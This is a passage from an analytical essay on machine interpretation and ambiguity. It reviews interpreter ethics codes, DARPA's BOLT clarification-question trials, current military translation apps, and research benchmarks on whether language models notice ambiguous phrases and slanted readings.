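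Other rules depend on someone who can be held accountable. An interpreter who takes the oath in an American federal court becomes an officer of the court for the length of the assignment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics*. AIIC has a disciplinary committee that penalises breaches of its code. A translation model can't be sworn in and has no career to lose, so the delegation that chooses the system will have to answer for it. That delegation therefore has a strong reason to want a record of why the system flagged one phrase and not another.

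Interpreters also rely on being in the room. AIIC's members require a direct view of the speaker, and under the draft revision of the hospital code, interpreters should notice when somebody looks confused. Mao caught the "paper tiger" mistake by watching Strong's face. A system in an earpiece misses these visual cues. A camera would supply some of them, but many delegations would object to a machine that analyzed their expressions.

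The profession may be moving away from the kind of rule that is easiest to program. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* calls the new version "not a list of rigid rules" and asks interpreters to choose the action likely to have the best outcome in the situation. NCIHC's *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)* says the text is still a draft and is intended for experienced professionals. A large language model could follow such guidance to some extent, but two delegations that share a system need to know beforehand when it will speak up, and an instruction to seek the best outcome doesn't tell them. It also leaves open whose outcome counts, which is a bigger problem between delegations than in a hospital, where everyone wants the patient to recover.

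AIIC's code has no article on AI, while CEPEJ's guidelines of June 2026 have a short section on it. CEPEJ asks courts that use automated systems to provide human oversight and a way to verify or correct the output. It urges particular caution in spoken exchanges, where meaning may depend on context, ambiguity or the speaker's intention.

It does not explain how the overseer should notice an ambiguity. A judge who knows only German and receives a fluent German sentence has no reason to suspect that the Kyrgyz original had two readings. Under CEPEJ's guideline on ambiguity, courts should not leave such choices to human interpreters, yet an automated system that prints one sentence makes the choice every time. Either someone who knows both languages has to listen along, which uses up much of the saving, or the system has to report the second reading.

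## Military speech translators, from a US trial of clarification questions to today's tools

In the early 2010s the US military funded speech translators that asked the speaker when a word was doubtful, as the Council of Europe now wants court interpreters to do. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for them through a programme called Broad Operational Language Translation (BOLT), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, ran the tests. According to NIST's *BOLT Phase 2 Activity B/C Evaluation Plan* (2013), the reason for the programme was that conversations through existing translators kept breaking down because the machines could not resolve ambiguous or misheard words before speaking a translation.

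Engineers built the systems in these trials before large language models existed, so the error rates below are weak evidence about current software. But the testers compared the same translator with its clarification questions switched on and off, and published accounts of today's military tools include no such comparison.

### From "tanks" to a question

BBN Technologies, a research company owned by the arms maker Raytheon, built a BOLT system that translated between English and Iraqi Arabic. Prasad, Kumar and colleagues describe the 2012 version in *Active Error Detection and Resolution for Speech-to-Speech Translation*. One of their examples is the question "Does the town have enough tanks?", which could be about armoured vehicles or storage containers, and Arabic has a different word for each.

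Suppose a soldier asks a local official this question. A speech recogniser turns the sound into English text and gives each word a confidence score. A translation program drafts an Arabic version, which the official does not hear yet. A set of detectors then searches the text and the draft for seven kinds of problem, including unknown names, idioms, unfinished sentences and words with several senses. If the detectors find more than one problem, the system ranks them by severity and deals with the worst.

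For a word with several senses, such as "tanks", the system wants two of four sources to agree before it speaks:

1. the sense of the Arabic phrase in the draft;
2. a list of English key phrases that people have assigned to each sense;
3. a classifier, which predicts the sense from the surrounding words;
4. the speaker.

If the key phrases or the classifier support the draft, the system goes ahead without a question. If neither does, it asks the soldier to confirm the sense used in the draft, and if he rejects it, the system reads out a list of senses. If he chooses containers, the translation program runs again and can use only Arabic phrases filed under that sense for "tanks". The soldier can also rephrase the sentence, or say "Go Ahead" to make the system use the current translation.

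Prasad and colleagues describe the four sources as independent, but the translation program and the classifier were trained on the same collection of military conversations. If "tanks" nearly always meant vehicles there, both would tend to choose that meaning, and the official would hear a question about armour without anybody having checked what the speaker meant. The same problem arose with *mokusatsu*, where a dictionary and an essay quoting it could be mistaken for two independent sources.

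In another of their examples, a soldier says "I am looking for the man in charge". The system replies that "charge" is ambiguous and offers three senses: being in command, payment and accusation. The question would seem absurd to an English speaker, because the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear. It could still prevent a mistranslation, since the software had not identified the right sense and might have translated "charge" as payment. Current language models handle such sentences easily, so a system built today could ask only about phrases that would puzzle a person.

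All these questions concern denotation. A soldier gives nothing away by saying he meant containers, but Wang Yi might well have refused to pick a tone from a list. BBN's annotators also had to list the senses beforehand, which they did for 110 words with at most five senses each. They would not have thought to include two kinds of "very sorry".

### The test of 2012

For the first test, BBN wrote sentences designed to make the translator fail, each containing one of the seven kinds of problem. English speakers practised on 25 sentences, then worked through the test material and answered the system's questions. This produced 103 usable interactions. The testers checked whether the system had translated the problem word or phrase correctly in the first draft and in the final translation.

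The intended meaning came across in 13 of the 103 draft translations (12.6%) and in 48 of the final ones (46.6%). For words with several senses, the count rose from 4 to 10 out of 18. Clarification took an average of 1.4 turns.

The improvement is large, but the figure for word senses is weaker evidence than it appears that asking about senses helps. The detectors correctly identified only three of the 18 sense ambiguities that the system's developers had planted (16.7%), yet six more sentences came out right. Some of those gains probably had another cause. For instance, a speaker asked about a misheard word may have rephrased the whole sentence and happened to replace the ambiguous word too.

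Telling the translation program which sense of an ambiguous word to use did not always help either. When BBN did this in a separate test on 164 written sentences, wrong senses fell from 68 to 22, but correct ones rose only from 95 to 108. In the other 34 sentences, the program had no usable Arabic phrase for that sense and left the word untranslated, up from one sentence without the help. An untranslated word is safer than a wrong one if the listener notices it, but the soldier would have answered a question and still not got his meaning across.

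A rival team led by the research institute SRI built a system that asked more pointed questions, such as whether the speaker meant "patients" who need medical care or "patience" with a delay. In *Can You Give Me Another Word for Hyperbaric?*, Ayan, Mandal and colleagues report results for 121 sentences that NIST had collected, each with one planned difficulty. Clarification succeeded for 88 of them. Among those 88, the difficult part came out fully correct in 54, partly correct in 23 and wrong in 11. It was therefore fully correct in 45% of all 121 sentences, close to BBN's 46.6%, though the two teams did not score in quite the same way.

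BBN's 2012 system asked clarification questions only of the English-speaking soldier. It used an ordinary translator, with no checks, for what the official said in Arabic. When an army uses the device to gather information, the official's answers matter at least as much as the soldier's questions.

Prasad and colleagues point out two shortcomings in their test. Every sentence had a planned error, but many sentences in real conversation have none, so the test could not measure how often the system would interrupt unnecessarily. Also, two people talking through a translator can repair some misunderstandings without help, though this takes time. A fair test would compare the system's questions with those repairs.

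### Questions on, questions off

Over five days in January 2015, NIST compared speech translation with and without clarification questions. *Error-Tolerant Speech-to-Speech Translation*, by Kumar, Hewavitharana and colleagues, reports how BBN's system did. Nine pairs took part, each with one native speaker of English and one of Iraqi Arabic. A soundproof glass wall separated the two speakers, so they could see each other but talk only through the translator. Each pair had two two-hour sessions, one with questions on and one with them off, and NIST varied the order.

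In each of the 238 conversations, one speaker had eight minutes to reach a goal, such as finding out how much damage a disaster had done. Six judges then rated how far they agreed that the speaker had reached the goal and that the translation was adequate, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

| | Questions on | Questions off |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 113 | 125 |
| Goal reached, all scenarios | 2.27 | 2.40 |
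| Goal reached, hard scenarios | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| Goal reached, easy scenarios | 2.47 | 2.73 |
| Translation quality | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| English speaker's turns per conversation | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Average length in seconds | 396 | 378 |

With clarification questions turned on, the English speakers needed 15% more turns, the pairs got through about 10% fewer conversations, and they reached their goals no more often. The 0.13 gap between the goal scores is too small, in a trial with nine pairs, to prove that the questions did harm. The average score was 2.40 out of 3, so there was also little room for improvement.

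The judges nevertheless gave the questions an average of 1.70 for helpfulness, well towards the "agree" end of the scale. A developer relying on that rating alone would have kept the feature, even though conversations with the questions had gone no better, on average, than those without them.

In the hard scenarios, the goal score was 2.10 with questions and 2.00 without, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that questions help when the translator performs poorly. But they classed a scenario as hard if its score in the sessions without questions was below average, and sorting scenarios this way can produce such a gain by itself.

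In Kumar and colleagues' figures, scores with questions were 0.10 higher on the hard scenarios and 0.26 lower on the easy ones. Regression to the mean could produce this pattern even if questions made no difference. For example, suppose two equally difficult scenarios each deserve a score of 2.3, but in the session without questions one scores 2.0 by chance and the other 2.6. The first would be classed as hard and the second as easy. There is no reason for the same luck to recur in the session with questions, so both would score about 2.3. The questions would then seem to have added 0.3 to the hard scenario and taken 0.3 from the easy one.

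The questions may still have helped in difficult conversations, but these figures can't show whether they did. To find out, the testers would have needed a measure of difficulty that didn't depend on the scores they were comparing, perhaps by counting the unusual words in each scenario or running a separate round of conversations without clarification questions.

Part of the contrast with 2012 comes from the input, since the recogniser got 23% of the words wrong in that year's trick sentences but only about 6% in the English conversations of 2015. With fewer mistakes to correct, each question was less likely to be useful. Even so, the system asked 420 questions in 113 conversations, or one every 107 seconds. In one exchange, a speaker began "Yeah, about that" and said he would have to talk to his superiors. The system recognised every word correctly but stopped to ask whether "yeah" was a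 name.

The 2015 version also asked only about speech it might have misheard. BBN had left out questions about word senses to make the system simpler and quicker to use, so it would have translated "Does the town have enough tanks?" without asking which kind of tank the speaker meant. The evaluation therefore doesn't show whether asking about a second meaning is worthwhile, but it gives an idea of the drawbacks of interrupting speakers, which apply to any spoken question.

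Neither test measured the harm done when the other side overhears a clarification question. In 2015 the glass wall kept each speaker from hearing the questions put to the other, and an Iraqi villager who knew no English would not have understood the English ones anyway. Diplomats often understand the other side's language, so a question asked aloud about "very sorry" would have done them more harm.

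### A translator that stays out of the way

The US Army bought BBN's translator, but without the clarification questions. Raytheon (2017) announced a $4 million order for software licences for the Machine Foreign Language Translation System (MFLTS) and called the order the system's first large-scale fielding. The system translated Iraqi Arabic and Pashto. The soldier wore a phone on his vest and held a microphone to his own mouth, then to the other person's.

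Three of its developers explain their choice in Meermeier, Colbath and Lillie's *Portable speech-to-speech translation on an Android smartphone*. If a machine asks, as a human interpreter might, whether "magazine" means a warehouse or a part of a gun, it becomes a third party in the conversation, and two people have to wait for it. The developers adopted the rule that "any system output comes at a premium".

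They had also tried two simpler checks. In one, the phone repeated the English words it had recognised, so that the soldier could stop it if they were wrong. In the other, it translated its Arabic back into English and read that out first. Soldiers disliked both, preferring to let a mistake through and sort it out in the next few sentences. They did appreciate having a quick way to abort a translation.

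This is useful evidence about what people will put up with at a checkpoint, though Meermeier and colleagues describe their own product and give no figures for these preferences. Soldiers can correct only the mistakes they notice. If the phone transcribes "Gonzales" as "guns all us", the other person looks puzzled and the soldier tries again. If the soldier asks about "tanks", meaning water tanks, and the phone translates the word as armoured vehicles, the official may calmly answer that the town has none, and the soldier may report a shortage of water storage.

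Neither of the rejected checks would have caught that error. Repeating the recognised English would have produced "tanks", which is what the soldier said. Translating the Arabic back could also have produced "tanks", because English uses that word for both Arabic words. A speaker can only spot the error if the system names the sense, as BBN's 2012 version did with "in command of".

A soldier at a checkpoint can also see that an official looks confused and try again, which governments often can't do. Witkoff, by contrast, was back in Washington's telephone conferences before anyone asked whose troops would leave Kherson. A rule that favours the flow of conversation therefore suits checkpoints much better than talks between governments.

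BBN also had a less intrusive version of its translator, with a touch screen and visual cues, but the 2015 evaluation tested the audio version. Many newer tools have a screen that both speakers already look at.

### What armed forces use now

The Southern European Task Force, Africa, is the US Army's command for Africa, though its headquarters are in Italy. Its most recent published trial took place in Luanda, Angola, in September 2025. In an earlier trial in Vicenza, Italy, soldiers and civilians tested a device that repeated and displayed the words it had recognised, according to MilitarySpot. The researchers wanted to know how well software trained on European French would handle the accents of French-speaking Africa.

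The US Army command SETAF-AF tried two free apps for translating between English and Portuguese during a week that US and Angolan army medical staff spent together. *SETAF-AF tests translation tech during Angola crisis response training* (Legros, 2025) does not name the preferred app but describes what people liked about it. The app could show the conversation side by side or face to face, so nobody had to pass the phone across. It also translated without a tap for each sentence and kept a log. A nurse said that he and his Angolan colleague talked normally and then gave each other time to read.

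Legros mentions no feature that shows a second translation or asks what a speaker meant. The testers were judging convenience, and Legros gives no measure of accuracy. Simkins (2025), in *Soldiers stress-test translator tech to bridge allied language gaps*, suggests that such an app could be vital in life-or-death situations, but the trial consisted of hospital visits, training sessions and a press conference, among people who were trying to understand each other.

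At the press conference, a public affairs officer used the app to record interviews and produce a transcript and a summary. This makes the app's choice of words the official record, which nobody can check later unless the log also keeps the original Portuguese.

British forces are developing a similar tool. Cyber & Specialist Operations Command's *Project VERITAS* (2025) describes an Android app that works offline, since soldiers in some places must avoid sending radio signals. It covers seven languages, including Ukrainian, Russian and Mandarin, and was about to enter pilot trials in December 2025. It is planned first for medics, who often have no interpreter. The app turns speech into text, translates the text and reads the result aloud, as BBN's did, but the published description doesn't mention any step for checking meaning with the speaker.

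The command says that, unlike generative AI, its three models are deterministic, "meaning they focus on accuracy and reliability". A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to test but doesn't make the output right. If the app translates a sentence using the wrong meaning, it will repeat the error every time it gets that sentence.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory has given soldiers a translator called ULTRA, which works offline and can handle military jargon. In 2026 the laboratory agreed with the Navy to develop a maritime edition within a year, according to the Army's *Army researchers partner with Navy to provide expeditionary AI translation tool* (2026). One intended use is conversation between ships' bridges. Two captains on the radio cannot see the puzzled look that helps soldiers at a checkpoint notice a misunderstanding, so it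 would be hard for them to recover from misreading a phrase that could be either a courtesy or a warning. The announcement promises speed, security and accuracy but does not mention alternative readings or clarifying questions.

At the African Lion exercise in Morocco in May 2026, American and Moroccan personnel showed the US Secretary of the Army a radio network with built-in real-time translation (Birk 2026, *'MC Hammer' radio delivers tactical edge that is too legit to quit*). The proof of concept was mainly meant to combine information from allied sensors into one shared picture of the battlefield.

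None of these accounts describes a tool that flags a second possible meaning or asks the user about one. Most are press releases, which don't list every function, so one of the tools may have such a feature. But questioning the user would be a conspicuous feature, and a publicist would probably mention it. Going by what the armed forces have published, their current tools settle on one translation. They are well ahead of BBN's 2012 system in languages, size and convenience, but they appear to do less to resolve ambiguity.

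### Too few linguists

In *The False Hope Of AI For Warzone Language Needs*, Michal Rahimi (2026) argues that armies should not rely on such tools for their most important work. Rahimi criticizes AI translation for bias, invented content, poor performance in languages with little training data, and a weak grasp of cultural nuance. Rahimi therefore considers human linguists essential in intelligence, coalition warfare and other operations where accuracy and trust matter most. In a passage that Hult (2026) circulated on a language policy mailing list, Rahimi says that linguists "truly outshine AI" in dealing with a language's culture and biases.

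If Rahimi is right, an army would miss its linguists most when judging connotation. Someone who has lived with a language knows who would say 好自为之 to whom, and how it would sound. The Israeli military seems to have reached a similar view. Ynetnews' *'Machines can't replace people'* reports that the military expanded language training after the war in Gaza, and that students learn from slang, songs and social media posts as well as textbooks. A Farsi teacher there says students need to know what an Iranian speaker thinks and why, because it shows in how he talks.

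By Rahimi's own figures, however, the British and American militaries have far fewer linguists than they need. In 2016 fewer than 500 people in the three British services had a professional working command of a foreign language. Under American guidelines, at least 80% of special operations forces should have a minimum foreign-language proficiency, but by 2023 only three of the Army's eight active-duty special operations formations had met that target. Rahimi attributes the British shortage to decades of neglect, including the decision to make languages optional for pupils from 2004, and calls on both countries to recruit and train more linguists.

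Even a government that took this advice would wait years to benefit. Doney (2017), in *Army language translation system assists Soldiers' readiness*, says that training an American Army linguist in one language takes six to 16 months. Doney managed the MFLTS programme and had a product to promote, but nobody disputes that learning Pashto takes a long time. The command that ran the trial in Luanda deals with 54 African countries. Angola alone has more than 40 local languages besides Portuguese, and no training plan could cover them all. The visiting medical team had three translators, but they were often busy, so the nurse used the app.

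The realistic alternative to a machine is often a local interpreter, or nobody. Divergent Options' *An Assessment of Human-Technological Teaming Solutions for Intelligence Collection Purposes* (2026) says that American intelligence collectors rely heavily on interpreters hired on the spot. Without careful vetting, such an interpreter may use the collector's reports to settle a tribal, ethnic or business dispute. Collectors also have to hold back some questions because the interpreter isn't cleared to hear them. Unlike an offline app, a local interpreter paid by the army may have other loyalties, so the army faces a milder version of the risk Witkoff took in using the Kremlin's interpreter.

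Some people in special operations doubt that language skills are so important. An article from SWCS, the US Army's special warfare school, notes that many units have given language training low priority before deploying and have still carried out their missions and built networks of partners. But units can complete a mission without learning what they misunderstood, so this record is weak evidence that misunderstandings were rare.

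The shortage is a good reason to use a machine where nobody else is available and the speakers can correct each other, but it doesn't make the machine any better at tone. A medic who needs to know where it hurts should use the app. A commander who receives an ambiguous message from an opposing force can usually take an hour to find a linguist, and has much more to lose from a confident mistake. The Navy's director of the programme behind ULTRA's maritime edition wants sailors to communicate "without the need for translator personnel". That may be fine when they are asking for directions, but it is risky when they are interpreting a threat.

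Where linguists are scarce, flagging doubtful phrases could let one linguist support several conversations at once. Suppose the translators send only those phrases to a linguist at headquarters, and each takes a minute to resolve. If each conversation produces one such phrase every ten minutes, the linguist could in theory serve ten conversations, but in practice perhaps five or six, because some phrases would arrive at the same time. If each conversation instead produced one every 107 seconds, the rate of questions from BBN's 2015 system, the same linguist could not keep up with two conversations.

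The arrangement also depends on the machine detecting the right phrases. Detectors like BBN's in 2012 missed most of the ambiguous words, so a headquarters linguist would never have heard about them.

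## Tests of whether a model notices a second reading

Sending doubtful phrases to a remote linguist would work only if today's models notice them more reliably than BBN's detectors did in 2012. Researchers have tested whether models notice such phrases using grammatical puzzles, word senses, photographs, sarcasm and a board game about diplomacy. The newest results suggest that models frequently miss the difficulty in a phrase on their own, but can often translate the phrase well once somebody points it out.

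### Calibration

A system that flags only uncertain phrases must estimate how uncertain each one is, usually as a probability. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the system is right. Suppose a system translates ten phrases and gives each translation a 70% chance of matching what the speaker meant. If about seven match, the system is well calibrated, but if only four do, it is overconfident.

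A well-calibrated system can still be useless for flagging doubtful phrases. If it assigns 70% confidence to each of ten phrases and gets seven right, its users can't tell which three to check. Another system might assign 100% to five of the phrases and get all five right, then assign 40% to the other five and get two right. It also gets seven right and is just as well calibrated, but its users know which five phrases to check.

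Ten phrases are too few to test a system's calibration. A perfectly calibrated system that assigns 70% confidence to every answer would get exactly seven out of ten right only about 27% of the time, so testers need hundreds of phrases.

These tests also require known right answers, which is a problem when the ambiguity is deliberate. Nobody can mark a translation of "very sorry" as right or wrong when the two governments never agreed on what it meant. A tester could ask a panel of native speakers how the phrase sounds to them, and compare the share who heard an apology with the system's 70% estimate. That would measure how listeners take the phrase, which is usually what a delegation wants to know. Some evidence suggests that such panels would agree well enough to be useful. Holter and colleagues found that people give similar rankings of how open descriptions are to interpretation, and that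 these rankings match the number of interpretations people actually give.

### Ambiguity or ignorance

A model can be unsure about a phrase because the phrase is ambiguous, in which case a perfect translator with the same information would be unsure too. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input. A model can also be unsure because it doesn't know the language well enough. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English that has to work in a language with little training data. More training data would reduce the model's epistemic uncertainty, but no amount would resolve an ambiguous phrase.

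Suppose an AI interpreter assigns a 55% probability to the courteous reading of Wang Yi's idiom. If it is unsure because Chinese speakers disagree about the tone, it should flag the phrase or, if the setting allows, ask him what he meant. If it is guessing because it has rarely seen the idiom, it should refer the phrase to someone who knows Chinese, since flagging two possible tones would present its own ignorance as ambiguity in the idiom.

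A single confidence score doesn't distinguish ambiguity in the input from a probable mistake by the model. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that a model may be unsure about ambiguous input and still give an acceptable answer, so low confidence is a misleading sign of error there, although developers often treat it as one. Both of the paper's remedies depend on first estimating, separately, whether the input is ambiguous. One uses this estimate to choose between error predictors trained on ambiguous and unambiguous examples, and the other uses it to adjust the confidence score.

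### Drawing several translations

A developer who samples many translations of a sentence and sorts them into groups by meaning can also measure how far they spread. Suppose ten Arabic translations of "Does the town have enough tanks?" include six about armoured vehicles and four about storage containers. The spread across the groups is their entropy:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of translations in group *i*, and ln is the natural logarithm, which gives entropy in nats. For a 60/40 split, the entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67 nats. It would be 0 if all ten translations had the same meaning, 0.33 for a nine-to-one split and 0.69 for an even split. A developer could have the system flag every sentence whose entropy is above a threshold such as 0.5.

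This test fails if all the samples share one bias, as they might with *mokusatsu*, because the entropy would then be zero despite the ambiguity. It also fails if the samples differ only because the model lacks knowledge. A model with a poor grasp of Arabic might alternate between the two words for "tank" even after a sentence about drinking water. The entropy would again be 0.67, but the soldier would have nothing to clarify.

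Comparing different models can expose some biases that repeated samples from one model share. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined answers on which a model's own samples hardly varied, and found that different models disagreed more about the wrong answers than the right ones. But a second model helps only if its biases differ, and many models were probably trained on the same lists of famous translation mistakes.

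Sampling also misses any ambiguity that carries over into the translation. If Putin said *vyvod*, all ten English versions might use "withdrawal". The entropy would then be zero, but Witkoff would still not know whose troops were leaving.

### The owner's cat

*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used both sampling and direct questions. The researchers built a set of 5,712 short Chinese phrases and sentences, 2,414 of them grammatically ambiguous. For example, 保护主人的猫 can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". Each model translated each sentence into English 50 times. The researchers then grouped the translations with a program they had trained on 200,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 had labelled as equivalent or not.

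The ambiguous sentences produced only slightly more varied translations. When the researchers pooled translations from all the models, average entropy was 1.29 for ambiguous sentences and 1.01 for unambiguous ones. With averages this close, a threshold low enough to catch most of the ambiguous sentences would probably also flag many unambiguous ones.

The models also became much more certain after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests. The table gives the share of translations with each reading of the cat phrase for four of Alibaba's Qwen models. The shares before tuning don't add up to 100% because some translations were poor or had other meanings.

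| Model | Before tuning: cat protects owner / protect the cat | After tuning: cat protects owner / protect the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% / 42% | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4% / 86% | 0% / 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% / 46% | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% / 86% | 0% / 100% |

After tuning, each model gives the same reading every time, but the two smaller models give the opposite reading from the two larger ones. Somebody who sampled only one model would conclude that the phrase is clear. Comparing a small model with a large one would reveal the ambiguity in this phrase, but not in 保护的是弱者, which can mean that somebody protects the weak or that the weak do the protecting. None of the translations that Mo and colleagues tabulate for these four models, before or after tuning, use the second reading, which is less usual but which a speaker could mean.

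Asking the models directly worked no better. Mo and colleagues asked 12 models whether each sentence was ambiguous, allowing only yes or no as an answer. Ten of them were right less often than a program that always answers "no", which would score 58% on this set. Many gave the same answer to almost everything. Letting the models reason in writing first made their answers more balanced. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-32B sometimes gave only one reading. At other times it described both correctly, then dismissed one as less natural and called the sentence unambiguous. The second failure is easier to fix in an interpreter, because the system could show the user the reading it had dismissed.

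These results understate what the best systems can do. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have, and the sentences averaged about seven characters and came without context. A yes-or-no question is also a poor test of whether a model can write a useful flag, because a delegation needs to know all the plausible readings. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) treats detecting an ambiguity and listing those readings as separate tasks.

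### Benchmarks since 2023

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, the first broad test of this kind for language models. It contains 1,645 pairs of English sentences. Annotators decided whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A pair counts as ambiguous if the answer depends on how one reads the sentences. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or politely break bad news, and only the second reading contradicts "The cat was not hit by a car".

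When GPT-4, then the newest model, wrote out the readings of ambiguous sentences, human judges accepted its answers in 32% of cases, compared with 90% for the readings in the dataset. It also contradicted itself on 76% of the pairs of readings, agreeing that the sentence might mean either one, but also that it could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second.

Liu and colleagues also used a smaller model to look for ambiguity in 200 political claims fact-checkers had examined. It flagged 89% of the claims the fact-checkers had described as ambiguous, but these made up only about one in eight of all the claims it flagged. Some of the others really were ambiguous in ways the fact-checkers had not mentioned, so the false alarm rate is lower than it looks, though probably still too high for a busy minister.

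Later tests had models translate ambiguous text instead of explaining it. *DMDTEval* (2025) covers words whose translation depends on the subject area. In *VIDA* (Pan, Wang and Biemann, 2026), the deciding evidence is in a picture. Each of the 2,500 items pairs an image with an English caption that two language models judged ambiguous on its own, and the system has to use both to translate the caption into Chinese. The best model without special training, Qwen3.5-27B, resolved every ambiguous expression in 46% of the test items. The hardest items contained collective nouns that a translator had to make more specific by looking at the picture, and neither of the two strongest models without special training got more than 16% of these items fully right.

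The low scores matter for any plan to give an AI interpreter a camera, because a model may have the deciding evidence in view and still not use it. But *VIDA* rewards a system only for resolving an ambiguity, and its images always contain the answer. In a diplomatic meeting, nothing in the room may show whether a foreign minister is giving advice or a warning, so a system that learned from such tests always to pick one reading would be badly prepared.

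The most demanding recent test is *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026). Contributors supplied 3,456 examples in 109 languages, each with a correct human translation and rules that any good translation must satisfy. In one example, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. A Czech translation has to give the nurses a gender, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google Translate all used a feminine word for them.

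Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied all the rules in 37% to 44% of 911 selected examples, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 28% to 36%, depending on which model checked the translations. Zouhar and colleagues accepted an example only if at most two of up to ten models translated it correctly, so these results don't show how often models fail on ordinary text. Newer models may do better.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence about noticing. The models' average pass rate was 7.3% when they translated the examples without help and 89.8% when they first saw the contributors' rules. Part of that gain proves little, because some rules give away the answer, such as one explaining that "babka" means a pastry. But the models could usually produce a good translation once they knew where the difficulty was. Having them write their own rules before translating raised the pass rate only to 13.0%.

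People miss things in the same way, though less often. Bilingual judges who had not seen the rules rated Gemini's translations at 77 out of 100 and the human translations at 81. After reading the rules, they lowered Gemini's score to 68 and raised the human score to 91. These results are a good reason to brief a machine before a meeting, just as AIIC's members ask to be briefed.

Having another model check the translations is a poor substitute for such a briefing. Models acting as general judges scored the same GPT-5.6 Sol translations between 76 and 90 out of 100, even though most of the translations broke the rules.

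### Tone and diplomacy

Most of these examples concern denotation, and some of the methods exclude connotation. In AmbiEnt, a second reading counts only if it changes what follows from the sentence, so the difference between "conduct yourself well" and "act accordingly" would usually not count. A tester could include this difference by pairing the idiom with a sentence such as "The speaker is rebuking the listener". Sampling can also miss the difference, because a program that sorts translations by meaning may group the courteous and scolding versions together.

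Mo and colleagues' test counts attention to connotation as a mistake. In one comparison, Qwen3-32B picked the wrong sentence as more ambiguous, partly because its verb "expect" had emotional connotations. The test was about grammar, but an interpreter might want to hear about those connotations.

Zouhar and colleagues' collection comes closer. About 8% of its examples test whether a translation keeps the style of the original, while 27% test words with several senses. In one recording, a German speaker sarcastically says *Na das hast du ja toll hingekriegt*. The translation has to sound sarcastic without stating the criticism. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced sincere praise, "Wow, you did a great job with that!" Gemini 3.5 Flash produced "Well, you really messed that up", which removes the irony. The human translator wrote "Well, you really made a great job of that, didn't you". An interpreter faces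 the same difficulty with Wang's idiom.

A famous Latin prophecy in the collection tests deliberate ambiguity. Depending on where one pauses, *Ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris* means either that a soldier will return and never die in war, or that he will never return and will die there. The rule requires a German translation that leaves his fate open. The human translator preserved both readings by leaving out the commas, but most models added commas that left only the reading in which he returns. They failed to keep the ambiguity even though their training data almost certainly included this line many times, with explanations of the trick.

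There appears to be no published benchmark of real diplomatic or military phrases with two tones. The nearest substitute is a version of the board game Diplomacy. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026), seven copies of one language model played European powers that had to balance conquest against welfare at home. Four negotiated in English and three in German, French or Arabic. Messages between the two groups went through one of five translation models, and the researchers ran 75 games.

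In 46 cases, the translation turned "disarmament" into its opposite, "armament". Games with more of these reversals also had more failed orders (a correlation of 0.32) and more clashes over territory (0.34). A standard automatic measure of translation quality barely registered the reversals (0.08) and was far more sensitive to surface faults, such as a missing date or a translator's opening remark like "here is the translation".

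The researchers also counted shifts in formality. In games with German, the translators sometimes turned casual English such as "Let's stick to the deal" into something like "It is in our mutual interest". Games with more of these shifts tended to have fewer clashes and failed orders, though the link was too weak to rule out chance. Extra politeness may make negotiators easier to deal with, but this was only a correlation and the players were language models, so it is weak evidence of how a foreign minister would react. A delegation that meant to sound blunt might also object to being made more polite.

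### Slant

A model can also favour one reading because of the language it works in, the place where its developers trained it, or the person whose speech it is translating. Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) tested this in *We're Cooked!* by asking eight models to translate recipes. The requests, written in 17 languages, did not name the target language, but asked for a translation for an "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", words that differ partly in connotation. The sensible response was to ask which language the user meant.

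Most models instead picked one, often without explanation. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification most often. When the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, all eight models tended to choose Russian. The four Chinese models made similar choices, but no model defaulted to the main language of its developer's country. When GPT-5 switched language, its choices were closer to those of the Chinese models than to those of the other American ones, so a developer's nationality does not reliably predict a model's choice of language.

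The study's 15,680 responses come from 1,568 requests, each sent ten times at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical, so the repeats add little evidence. The researchers warn that choosing Russian may reflect patterns in the training data more than a political position.

There is less evidence about slant in ordinary translation. According to Gorovaia and colleagues' summary, Levit and colleagues (2025) found a leftward slant in translations from Hebrew into English and a rightward slant from English into Hebrew, though not in every model. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, compared machine translations of European Parliament speeches across 420 language pairs and found that speeches from the main parties of the left and right were translated better than those from outsider parties. This may be partly because outsiders say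 less predictable things. The effect would still matter in a negotiation, because a delegation with an unusual position would be translated less well.

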